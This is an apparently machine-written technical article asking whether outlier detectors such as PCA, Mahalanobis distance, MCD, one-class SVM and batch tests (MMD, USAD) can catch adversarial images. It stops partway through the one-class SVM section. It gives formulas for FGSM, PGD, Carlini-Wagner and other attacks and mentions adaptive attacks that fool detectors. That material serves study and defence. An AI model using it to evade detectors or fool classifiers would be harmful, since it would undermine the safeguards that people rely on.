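# Comparing classical and neural outlier detectors as detectors of adversarial images

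## Adversarial images, outlier detectors and the basic measurements

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make an image classifier mislabel it. A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The altered photograph still looks like a panda to a person, but the network labelled it a gibbon.

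Some defences try to make the classifier label adversarial images correctly. Others leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspect images before they reach it. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) uses this division to organise its survey of the field. One candidate for the detector is a general-purpose outlier detector, which analysts already use to find fraudulent payments or failing machines. Using one here raises the questions of whether it works on adversarial images at all, and whether the older statistical detectors or the newer neural ones work better.

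### How small is "slightly"?

A computer holds a picture as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three for a colour picture), here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Write $x$ for the clean image, meaning the unaltered one, and $x'$ for the altered version. The usual condition, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives it, is

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon,\qquad x'\in[0,1]^m,$$

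where $m$ is the number of values in the picture and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. In words: the largest change to any pixel is at most $\epsilon$, and the result must still be a valid picture. With $\epsilon=0.03$, a pixel of brightness 0.50 may end anywhere between 0.47 and 0.53. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives $x'$ a different label from $x$.

This condition limits how much each pixel changes but not how many pixels change. Other attacks measure the change by straight-line distance, the $L_2$ distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In a 28 by 28 pixel image, changing one pixel by 0.1 and changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 are equally large under the maximum rule, but the $L_2$ distances are 0.1 and 2.8. Both measures are proxies for how noticeable a change is to a person, which is harder to put in a formula.

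### The attacks that recur

Six attacks are common in experiments on detectors. Five use gradients, which measure how fast some output of the classifier changes as each pixel grows brighter. To compute a gradient directly, the attacker needs full access to the classifier, and an attack with this access is called a white-box attack. The sixth, the Boundary attack, is a black-box attack because it needs only the labels that the classifier returns.

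**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

$L$ is the loss, which grows as the classifier gets the true label $y$ more wrong, and $\theta$ is the classifier's parameters. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, unless it reaches 0 or 1 first. If the loss is roughly linear near $x$, with gradient $g$, then a change $\eta$ raises it by $\sum_i \eta_i g_i$. With each $|\eta_i|$ capped at $\epsilon$, that sum is largest when $\eta_i=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which is why the method uses only the sign. The gain is then $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. It adds up over thousands of pixels, so a change too faint to notice in any one of them can still change the predicted label. A variant that uses the raw gradient instead of its sign drops the per-pixel limit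 and, as *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes, can leave larger local differences.

FGSM uses the whole perturbation budget even when a smaller change would fool the classifier. Carlini and Wagner note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that it was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest possible change. It can still be effective. In one test in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so its confidence was of little use as a warning.

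**BIM**, the basic iterative method, repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size, clipping the result after each step so that the total change stays within $\epsilon$. It is generally a stronger attack than FGSM. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin et al., 2016) introduced BIM and showed that many adversarial images still fool a classifier that receives them through a phone camera.

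**PGD** (projected gradient descent) works like BIM but starts from a random point within the permitted range, and may restart several times to look for the point with the highest loss. In the usual forms of BIM and PGD, there is no benefit to changing the image less than the budget allows, so both belong with FGSM among the attacks that make large changes.

**DeepFool** searches for the nearest point at which the label flips. If the classifier's boundary were flat, $f(x)=w^\top x+b=0$, the shortest step to it would be perpendicular, $-f(x)\,w/\|w\|^2$. Real classifiers have curved boundaries, so the algorithm approximates the boundary as flat, steps to it, and repeats until the label changes. Aldahdooh and colleagues report that DeepFool fools classifiers as often as FGSM does, with smaller changes to the image.

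**The Carlini-Wagner attack** also seeks a minimal change, by solving

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|+c\,g(x+\delta),\qquad g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\,-k\Big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, $Z(x')_i$ is the classifier's score for label $i$, and $t$ is the label that the attacker wants. The constant $c$ sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. The term $g$ stops falling once the score for $t$ exceeds every other label's score by $k$. With $k=0$, the attack settles just over the boundary; a larger $k$ produces a more confident mistake but requires a larger change. Carlini-Wagner images therefore vary with $k$, and a reader of a detection study needs to know its value.

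**The Boundary attack** starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier already mislabels. It moves this image towards the clean one in small random steps, keeping only the steps after which the classifier still mislabels it. With enough queries the final $L_2$ change is small, but stopping early leaves a larger one.

Each of these attacks is fixed when it targets only the classifier. An attacker who knows that a detector screens the classifier's inputs can modify most of these attacks to fool both, which makes them adaptive.

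### Evasion and poisoning

All six are evasion attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes attacks by the stage at which they happen. Under its definitions, evasion alters the inputs to a model that is already in use. Poisoning interferes with training, either by inserting or changing training examples (data poisoning) or by tampering with the model itself (model poisoning). Backdoor attacks involve both stages, since the attacker plants a pattern in the training pictures and later shows the finished model a picture with the same pattern.

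*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), a draft successor to that taxonomy, keeps evasion and data poisoning among its keywords, so both terms remain current. NIST (2026), which announced the draft on 9 November, says it focuses on attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions as well as returning answers. These systems are newer and more complex than image classifiers.

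A defender can use an outlier detector against both poisoning and evasion. To counter poisoning, the defender runs the detector over a training set and removes planted pictures. The detector can also guard against evasion if the defender runs it on each new picture as it arrives, before relying on the classifier's label.

### Outliers and novelties

An outlier is a data point that lies far from most of a data set, or in a region where the data set has few points. Whether a point is an outlier depends on the data set. For example, a photograph of a shoe is an outlier among handwritten digits but ordinary in a shop catalogue. It also depends on how one measures distance, and much of the disagreement between detectors comes from that choice.

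In outlier detection in the strict sense, an analyst fits the detector on data that may already contain outliers, and the detector must identify them and keep them from distorting its model of the normal data. The share of outliers in the fitting data is called the contamination. In novelty detection, the analyst fits the detector on clean data only and then tests whether each new point resembles that data. Novelty detection is the usual setting for adversarial images, because the defender has the classifier's training images, assumes they are clean, and does not know which attack to expect.

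In the literature on adversarial images, Aldahdooh and colleagues call a detector "unsupervised" if it is fitted on normal data alone and "supervised" if its training data also includes adversarial images. A general-purpose outlier detector, fitted in the usual way, has not seen adversarial images, so one should not expect it to perform similarly to a supervised detector on an attack that the supervised detector trained on. If a researcher adds unlabelled adversarial images to an outlier detector's fitting data, the setting is outlier detection again, and the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much of that data is adversarial.

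### Scores, thresholds and rates

Nearly every detector of this kind produces an outlier score, a number that is higher the less an input resembles the fitting data. The defender picks a threshold and flags every image that scores at or above it. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful attacks in the detection rate, leaving out altered images that the classifier still labels correctly.

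Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten pictures:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Adversarial images | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.50 the detector flags three of the five adversarial images (0.60, 0.80 and 0.90) and one clean image (0.70). The detection rate is 60% and the false-positive rate 20%. Other thresholds give other pairs:

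| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2/5 = 40% | 0/5 = 0% |
| 0.50 | 3/5 = 60% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 0.35 | 4/5 = 80% | 2/5 = 40% |

The same detector with the same scores can have a detection rate of 40% or 80% depending on the threshold, so a detection rate provides very little information without its false-positive rate.

Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. The five adversarial and five clean images form 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The adversarial image at 0.25 outscores two clean images,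 the one at 0.40 outscores three, the one at 0.60 outscores four, and those at 0.80 and 0.90 each outscore all five. The adversarial image therefore scores higher in 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 19 pairs, so the AUROC is 19/25 = 0.76. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 on average, and one that scores every adversarial image above every clean one gets 1. A value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank the outliers as more normal than the normal data.

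An AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no operator would accept. In the example above, an operator who can tolerate no false alarms catches 40% of the attacks, a figure that cannot be inferred from the AUROC of 0.76.

### Five families of detector

There are dozens of outlier detectors, and a convenient way to sort them comes from PyOD, a free software library for outlier detection that dates from 2017 and offers more than 50 of them behind a common interface. Its table of algorithms, as it stood in 2024, has five main types:

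- **Linear models** describe the normal data by a flat surface, an overall spread or a dividing boundary, and score a point by how badly it fits. Principal component analysis (PCA) and the one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) are in this group.
- **Proximity-based** detectors look at a point's surroundings, for instance the distance to its nearest neighbours or, in Local Outlier Factor, how sparse its neighbourhood is compared with theirs.
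- **Probabilistic** detectors mostly estimate how the normal data are distributed and give high scores to improbable points.
- **Ensembles** combine many simple detectors; Isolation Forest, which uses many random trees, is the one that appears most in what follows.
- **Neural networks** learn a description of the normal data. The common example is the autoencoder, which learns to copy its input, and its outlier score is the reconstruction error, the difference between the picture and the copy.

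The table also has a graph-based group with two entries. In the comparison between classical and neural detectors, "classical" refers to the first four families.

The grouping of detectors is a convention and should not be given much weight. PyOD classifies the one-class SVM as a linear model, although people generally run it with a kernel, which lets it draw a curved boundary around the data. Deep Isolation Forest is grouped with the ensembles rather than the neural networks, despite its name. A finding that "linear models" do well on some attack may therefore reflect the performance of only one detector.

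A detector's family also doesn't determine how well it performs, even on ordinary outliers. A benchmark that comes with PyOD tests ten classical detectors on 17 data sets, none of which contain adversarial images, and the ranking changes from one data set to the next. Isolation Forest reaches an AUROC of 0.998 on the shuttle data set, compared with 0.556 for Local Outlier Factor, but on the letter data set Local Outlier Factor does better, with 0.877 to Isolation Forest's 0.620. On optdigits, a set of handwritten digits, the nearest-neighbour detector gets 0.406, which is worse than guessing.

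The benchmark's set-up differs from the usual one for adversarial images in two ways. First, its code fits each detector on a random 60% of the data, outliers included, which makes the task outlier detection rather than novelty detection, where the fitting data are all clean. Second, it sets each detector's contamination parameter to the true share of outliers, which no defender would know. PyOD uses this parameter to set the threshold, so at 0.1 a detector flags about a tenth of the data it was fitted on. If those data are all clean, there is no contamination to estimate, and choosing 0.1 means accepting a false-positive rate of about 10% on them. The rate on new clean images may differ.

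## Are adversarial images outliers?

A defender who runs an outlier detector against adversarial images is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The attack moves an image away from where clean images lie.
2. In the representation that the detector reads (raw pixels, the classifier's hidden-layer activations or its outputs), the move is large compared with the ordinary variation among clean images.
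3. The detector's outlier score rises with that move.
4. A threshold set on clean images holds for new data and new attacks.

The defence needs all four premises to hold. Even if an attack pushes every image into a region that clean images never occupy, a detector could still miss the attack because that region begins very close to the clean images, or because the detector's score measures something else. The rest of this section tests premise 1, and later sections test the other three.

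Premise 1 can be read as a claim about distance from clean images or about probability, and an adversarial image can satisfy one reading without the other.

### How far an attack moves an image

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as horse and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. A common budget is $\epsilon=8/255$, or eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. If every number changes by the full budget, the Euclidean ($L_2$) length of the move is

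$$\sqrt{3072\times(8/255)^2}=\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.0314\times 55.4\approx 1.74.$$

No attack within this budget can move the image further. FGSM moves it almost that far, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner usually move it much less.

Clean photographs of different things are much further apart than an image can move at 8/255. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) removed duplicates from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured how far images lie from the nearest image of a different class. The distances ranged from 3.61 to 18.57. The largest possible move at 8/255 is less than half the smallest of these distances and less than a tenth of the largest.

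The maximum rule gives a similar result. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched the CIFAR-10 training set for the two most similar images with different labels. Even the closest pair differed by 0.212 in at least one value, about seven times the usual budget of 0.031. This smallest difference shrinks as the collection grows, because a larger collection has more chances to contain a close pair. Risse's smaller sample gave 0.27.

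These are distances between classes, so they are only upper bounds on the distance to the nearest image of any class, which may be much smaller. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) counts about 800 CIFAR-10 test images, 8% of the test set, as near-duplicates, meaning that another image shows the same object in the same pose.

Suppose a new clean photograph lies 10 units from its nearest neighbour in the detector's fitting data. If the attack moves it 1.74 units at right angles to the line between them, the distance becomes $\sqrt{10^2+1.74^2}\approx 10.15$, an increase of 1.5%. Right angles are a fair assumption for two unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The distance to the nearest neighbour varies by far more than 1.5% among clean photographs, so an adversarial image need not be an outlier by pixel distance.

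Pixel distance is also a poor measure of whether two pictures show the same thing. In an example from *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019), the Euclidean distance between a bird photograph and a nearly identical copy is 7.76, while a different picture is slightly closer to the photograph, at 7.69.

### Close to the original, yet improbable

The effect of changing an image depends on the direction of the change as well as its length. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) makes this point about human perception, with a CIFAR-10 horse that remains clearly a horse after an adversarial change of length 1.2. How much a change affects the image's probability also depends on both direction and length.

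Take a "photograph" of only two neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs usually have similar brightness, so suppose that their shared brightness varies widely, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the contrast between them varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Let both follow a bell curve, and start from the most typical image. A move of length 0.05 that brightens both pixels together multiplies the probability density by

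$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12(0.05/0.3)^2\right)\approx 0.99,$$

so the new image is almost as ordinary as the old one. A move of the same length that brightens one pixel and darkens the other multiplies it by

$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12(0.05/0.01)^2\right)\approx 0.000004.$$

The two altered images are equally close to the original, but the second would almost never occur in clean data. A detector that measures plain distance gives them the same score. To separate them, a detector has to account for the variation among clean images in each direction.

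Researchers often say that clean images lie on or near a manifold, a thin curved sheet within the space of all possible pixel values, and that attacks push images off it. This idea is plausible for an attack like FGSM, whose changes tend to look like fine grain. However, much of the evidence for it comes from the classifier's hidden layers, not from pixels.

### Adversarial without being improbable

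The definition of an adversarial image does not require the image to be improbable. An image's probability depends only on the data distribution, while whether it is adversarial also depends on the classifier.

Yang and colleagues proved that if images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels every clean image correctly and keeps the same label under any change of size up to $r$. This classifier assigns an image to the class with the nearest member. In the CIFAR-10 training set, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on adversarial changes. An altered image that fools an ordinary network would not fool this classifier, so the same image would be adversarial for one and harmless for the other, even though its probability under the data distribution is the same in both cases.

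Ordinary mistakes are another reason to think that an adversarial image need not be an outlier. A network that is right 95% of the time mislabels one in twenty clean test images, which come from the same distribution as the rest. If a small change moves a correctly labelled photograph into a region where such mistakes occur, the resulting image can be both adversarial and typical.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) gives a bound on how large these changes need to be. Its CIFAR-10 calculation replaces the real photographs with the output of a generative model, a network that turns 100 random numbers into an image, so that "within the distribution" has an exact meaning. The bound implies that any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of the images by a change that stays within the distribution and is no longer than a tenth of the image's length. For a uniformly mid-grey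 image, that tenth is $0.1\times0.5\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 2.8$, somewhat above the 1.74 allowed by a budget of 8/255. The result applies to the generator's images and may not hold for real photographs. It also shows only that such changes exist, not that common attacks find them.

The formulas of FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner contain no term that rewards or penalises leaving the distribution, so Premise 1 is an empirical claim about particular attacks.

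### New objects and noisy pictures

Outlier detectors have a better record with out-of-distribution images than with adversarial ones. Out-of-distribution images are of a kind that the classifier never saw in training, such as a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier. A detector that catches them may not catch adversarial images.

*Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on both problems, separates two ways in which an input can differ from the training data. In a semantic shift, the content is new, as with the shoe. In a covariate shift, the content belongs to a known class but its appearance has changed, as when a classifier trained on photographs receives a drawing of a dog. The survey classes adversarial images as covariate shifts that are closer to the training data than changes of style or setting. The correct label for an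 adversarial image of a horse is still "horse", but the digit classifier has no correct label for the shoe. A detector's success on shoes is therefore weak evidence that it can detect adversarial images, which involve no new content and a much smaller change.

Noisy images are harder to tell from adversarial ones. Suppose we change every value in one copy of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255, up or down at random, and every value in another copy by the same amount in the direction FGSM chooses. Both copies are at a Euclidean distance of 1.74 from the original. If the loss is linear and equally sensitive to all 3,072 values, the effects of FGSM's changes add up, while those of the random changes mostly cancel. The noise then typically changes the loss by a factor of $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$ less, which is why classifiers usually tolerate it. A detector that responds to any kind of grain will flag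 both copies, and each harmless noisy image it flags is a false positive.

### Testing images in batches

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested directly whether adversarial images follow the same distribution as clean ones. They also argued that the two distributions must differ, because a classifier would correctly label adversarial images that followed the distribution it had learned. Their experiments are better evidence than this argument, since classifiers also mislabel some clean images.

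They used a two-sample test, a statistical procedure that takes two batches and asks whether both could have come from the same source. Theirs relies on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $k(x,y)$ be a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and near 0 for very different ones. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\text{average } k(x,x')+\text{average } k(y,y')-2\times\text{average } k(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ come from one batch and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. If images resemble their own batch more than they resemble the other one, the result is above zero. Some difference will appear by chance, so Grosse and colleagues resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate how large a chance difference could be, and rejected a common source when the p-value fell below 0.05.

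They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size only if all 200 repetitions of the test rejected. On MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits, the numbers of adversarial images needed were:

| Attack | Images needed |
|---|---|
| Attack on a linear support vector machine, $\epsilon=0.25$ | 10 |
| FGSM on a neural network, $\epsilon=0.275$ | 50 |
| Saliency-map attack on a neural network, which changes a few influential pixels | 100 |
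| Attack on a decision tree, which changes about one pixel | not detected with 500 |

Clean batches passed the test about 95% of the time, as they should at this p-value.

This supports premise 1 for the attacks that make large changes, but an FGSM budget of 0.275 is very large. Over 784 pixels, it allows a move of up to $28\times0.275=7.7$, while Risse and colleagues found MNIST digits of different classes only 3.03 apart. The test did worst on the attack that changed the images least. It also responds to changes unrelated to attacks. Mirrored digits had an MMD of 0.306 from the original data, compared with 0.281 for FGSM at a budget of 0.07 and 0.105 for unaltered test digits.

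### USAD

USAD (Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection), a more recent batch test by Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), needs fewer images. They argue that the MMD mainly detects a shift in the average of a batch, and that attacks leave clearer traces in how a batch varies. Their test combines two statistics computed from the activations in the classifier's last hidden layer.

The variance discrepancy compares how widely the two batches are spread. With Zhou and colleagues' similarity score, the spread $V$ of a batch is 1 minus the average similarity between its members, and the statistic is $(V_{\text{clean}}-V_{\text{query}})^2$. The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy measures stability by adding faint random noise to each image 200 times, recording how the activations vary together, and comparing these patterns between the batches. The reasoning is that adversarial images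 tend to sit near the classifier's decision boundary, where small disturbances should matter more.

USAD then weights the two statistics by how they vary and overlap on clean data. To set the threshold, it pools the clean reference images with the query images, shuffles them into two new groups 100 times, and recalculates the combined statistic each time. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5% if the query images come from the same distribution as the reference images.

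Against PGD at $\epsilon=4/255$ on CIFAR-10, USAD flagged every batch of ten adversarial images. An MMD test on the same kind of activations flagged 29% of batches of ten and 83% of batches of fifty. USAD did worse at $\epsilon=1/255$, where it flagged between 22% (BIM) and 81% (FGSM) of batches even when they contained fifty images. When the attacker also optimised the PGD images against USAD, USAD's detection rate for batches of ten at $\epsilon=4/255$ fell to 82%.

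Those batches contained nothing but adversarial images. In practice most queries may be clean, and Zhou and colleagues also tried diluted batches, with PGD at 8/255 and 100 clean reference images:

| Adversarial share | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

Each cell gives the share of batches flagged, and a value near 5% is no better than the false-alarm rate. Larger batches help only to a limited extent. According to Zhou and colleagues' analysis, detecting half the adversarial share requires about four times the effective sample size, which is $nm/(n+m)$ for $n$ reference images and $m$ queries. With $n=100$, going from 50 to 1,000 queries raises the effective sample size only from 33 to 91, and it cannot exceed 100.

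Zhou and colleagues state that the test detects a difference in distribution, not an attack. They ran it on clean photographs from CIFAR-10.1, a later test set built to resemble CIFAR-10, and one statistic flagged 7.8% of the batches while the other flagged 9.8%. But attacked batches scored much higher. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, each statistic still flagged more than 99% of the PGD batches at 4/255. The test also requires access to the classifier's activations, and it can miss an attack that shifts the average activations without changing their spread or stability.

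### Why a detectable batch is not a detectable image

Both tests gain their power by combining weak evidence from many images. Suppose a score follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 for both clean and adversarial images, but its average is 0.5 higher for adversarial ones. For single images, a threshold 1.645 above the clean average has a 5% false-positive rate and detects only 13% of adversarial images, and the AUROC is 0.64. Averaging the scores of $n$ independent images divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt n$ but doesn't change the 0.5 difference. With the threshold reset to keep the false-positive rate at 5%, the test flags 47% of purely adversarial batches of ten and 97% of batches of fifty, even though most of the images have unremarkable scores individually.

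Some differences appear only when images are considered as a batch. Fifty copies of one clean photograph make a very unusual batch, although each copy is a typical image. The variance discrepancy would detect this, since it responds to batches that are too tightly packed as well as to those that are too spread out. Zhou and colleagues note that an attack can cause either. Tightly packed images in a region full of clean data are not outliers, so a detector that scores images one at a time would probably not flag them.

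The batch results thus support premise 1 for groups of images under several common attacks, though much less firmly when the changes are small. They do not establish that a typical adversarial image is improbable, which would have to be true for a detector to reject images one by one. Zhou and colleagues present USAD as a monitor that flags a stream of queries, after which another method has to find the adversarial images. They also derive a ranking of the images in a flagged batch by how much each contributed to the result, but their 5% guarantee covers only the batch.

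To detect individual adversarial inputs, Grosse and colleagues tried Tukey's test (a standard rule for flagging extreme values), several distance thresholds, and their own two-sample test applied to a single input. They found that many of these simple outlier detectors could not handle high-dimensional data with good confidence, so they switched to a supervised method that trains the classifier with an extra label for adversarial inputs. Their list of simple detectors did not include Local Outlier Factor, Isolation Forest or the one-class SVM, which use more of the structure of the clean data than a single distance threshold does.

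## How the classical detectors score an image

Premise 3 is that a detector's outlier score rises when an attack moves an image. Whether it does depends on the score's formula. One test case is enough to compare most of the formulas. In it, an attack has moved each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph up or down by 8/255, so the whole change has a Euclidean length of 1.74. Below, $d$ is the number of values in an image and $n$ is the number of clean images in the fitting data. The detectors here take raw pixels as input, although a defender can also give them a classifier's hidden-layer activations.

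### PCA and the Mahalanobis distance

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes an image by a new set of axes, called components, instead of by its pixels. The first component is the direction in which clean images vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to the first in which they vary most, and so on. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) applied PCA to the CIFAR-10 training set and obtained 3,072 components, one for each pixel value. In photographs, the first components are broad patterns of light and dark, and the last ones are mostly fine grain.

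Let $\mu$ be the average clean image, $u_j$ the $j$-th component and $\lambda_j$ the variance of clean images along it. An image's coordinate on that component is $z_j=u_j^\top(x-\mu)$, and its squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$D^2(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{z_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

The formula measures each coordinate in standard deviations, so a small move counts for a lot in a direction where clean images hardly vary. Suppose a component has a variance of 0.0001, which is a standard deviation of 0.01. If an attack shifts the image by 0.05 along it, the component's term becomes

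$$\frac{(z+0.05)^2}{0.0001}=\frac{z^2}{0.0001}+1000\,z+25.$$

The middle term averages zero over clean images, so the shift adds 25 to the squared score on average. Along a component with a variance of 0.09, the same shift adds only 0.03.

An extra 25 from a shift along one component may still be too little to notice. If clean images follow a bell curve along every component, $D^2$ has an average of $d=3072$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}\approx 78$. But the attack in the test case changes every pixel, and its effect can add up over many components. If the change is spread evenly over all components, it shifts the image by about 0.031 along each one, which adds 9.8 to $D^2$ for each component with a variance of 0.0001. A thousand such components would add about 9,800, or 125 standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance should therefore respond strongly to a faint change spread over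 many pixels, as long as enough of that change falls on components with little variance. Random noise of the same length would score about as high.

The formula treats the clean images as one elliptical cloud. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and an image in an empty gap between two of them can have a low score because it lies close to the overall average. The formula also depends on accurate estimates of $\lambda_j$, and the smallest ones, which matter most for detecting attacks, are the hardest to estimate. If there are fewer clean images than pixel values per image, some estimated variances are zero and the formula divides by zero. The usual remedies are to add a small constant to every variance or to leave out the last components, but both make the score less sensitive to attacks.

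Some PCA detectors use a simpler score, the squared error left after rebuilding the image from its first $k$ components, $\sum_{j>k}z_j^2$. This is a reconstruction error like an autoencoder's, except that PCA's reconstructions must all lie on a flat surface.

#### The robust version

Outliers in the fitting data can inflate the estimated variances. Suppose 99% of the fitting images have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some component, and the other 1% lie at a distance of 1 from the mean. The estimated variance rises from 0.0001 to about 0.01, so a shift of 0.05 adds 0.25 to the score instead of 25.

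The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator avoids this by computing the average and the variances from only the most compact subset of the data. It looks for the subset of a given size, usually somewhat more than half the data, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. In the example, this subset leaves out the distant 1%, so the shift adds roughly 25 again. PyOD uses the resulting Mahalanobis distances as the outlier scores.

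MCD is useful when a defender suspects poisoning. It is less useful in novelty detection, because the images it leaves out are genuine but unusual photographs. Leaving them out also makes the smallest variances harder to estimate.

### The 2016 PCA result

Hendrycks and Gimpel tried this idea on attacked images in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016). They divided each coordinate $z_j$ by its standard deviation $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ (whitening) and kept only the last components, starting from the 700th of 784 on MNIST, the 2,500th of 3,072 on CIFAR-10, and the 10,000th on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. An image's outlier score was the variance of its remaining coordinates. Whitened coordinates of clean images average about zero, so this score is nearly the Mahalanobis distance restricted to the last components.

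Restricting the sum to the last components helps most when the change is small. Suppose an attack of length 0.2 is spread evenly across all components, and the last 573 components of CIFAR-10 each have a variance of 0.0001. The attack then adds about 75 to the squared distance through these 573 components. This increase is 0.95 standard deviations for the full sum, which has a standard deviation of 78, and 2.2 standard deviations for the sum over the last 573 components alone, which has a standard deviation of 34.

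Hendrycks and Gimpel used FGSM with a step of 10/255 and an iterative attack with steps of 1/255, and kept an attacked image only if the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong label a probability above 50%. Their AUROCs were:

| Data set | FGSM | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.928 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.000 | 0.924 |

On all three data sets, every FGSM image scored more than ten standard deviations above the average clean image. On MNIST the gap was more than ten billion standard deviations.

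A gap of ten billion is suspicious, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) explains where it comes from. The border pixels of an MNIST digit are almost always exactly zero, and the last principal components are concentrated on those pixels. The last 74 components together hold less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training set. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST score uses about 85 components, so most of its terms are divided by numbers very close to zero. Any attack that brightens the border therefore gets an enormous score, and a defender could catch it just as well by checking whether the border is black.

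*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* concludes that the method is specific to MNIST and ineffective on CIFAR, which is hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-10 figures in the table. The size of the changes may partly explain the discrepancy. An FGSM step of 10/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by 2.2, while an attack that minimizes the change alters the last components much less.

Later work supports this idea under certain assumptions. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) compared 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images and found that their coordinates overlapped completely on the major components but separated clearly on the least significant ones. The paper assumes that the adversarial change is independent of the image, so the variance along a component rises from $\lambda_j$ to $\lambda_j$ plus the variance of the change. The relative increase is larger when $\lambda_j$ is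 smaller. The paper also assumes that every attack uses its full perturbation budget, an assumption that fits FGSM much better than DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner.

Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that future attacks might bypass their detectors completely. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that attackers have since done so. The 2016 result is therefore good evidence that some fixed attacks leave traces in low-variance directions, but it gives little reason to rely on a PCA detector as a defence.

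### The one-class SVM

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the clean data and scores a new point by how far it falls outside. It maps each image $x$ to a point $\phi(x)$ in another space and looks for a flat surface that separates the mapped images from the origin:

$$\min_{w,\xi,\rho}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top\phi(x_i)\ge\rho-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

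The vector $w$ sets the direction of the boundary, and $\rho$ sets its offset. Each $\xi_i$ measures how far image $i$ falls on the wrong side of the boundary, so the sum penalizes leaving clean images outside it.

Nobody has to compute $\phi$ directly. The solution needs only a kernel, a measure of similarity between two images, and the usual choice is $k(x,y)=\exp(-\gamma\|x-y\|^2)$. The outlier score is then

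$$s(x)=\rho-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x),$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are zero or positive and add up to 1. The images with non-zero weights are the support vectors, and the others play no part in scoring.

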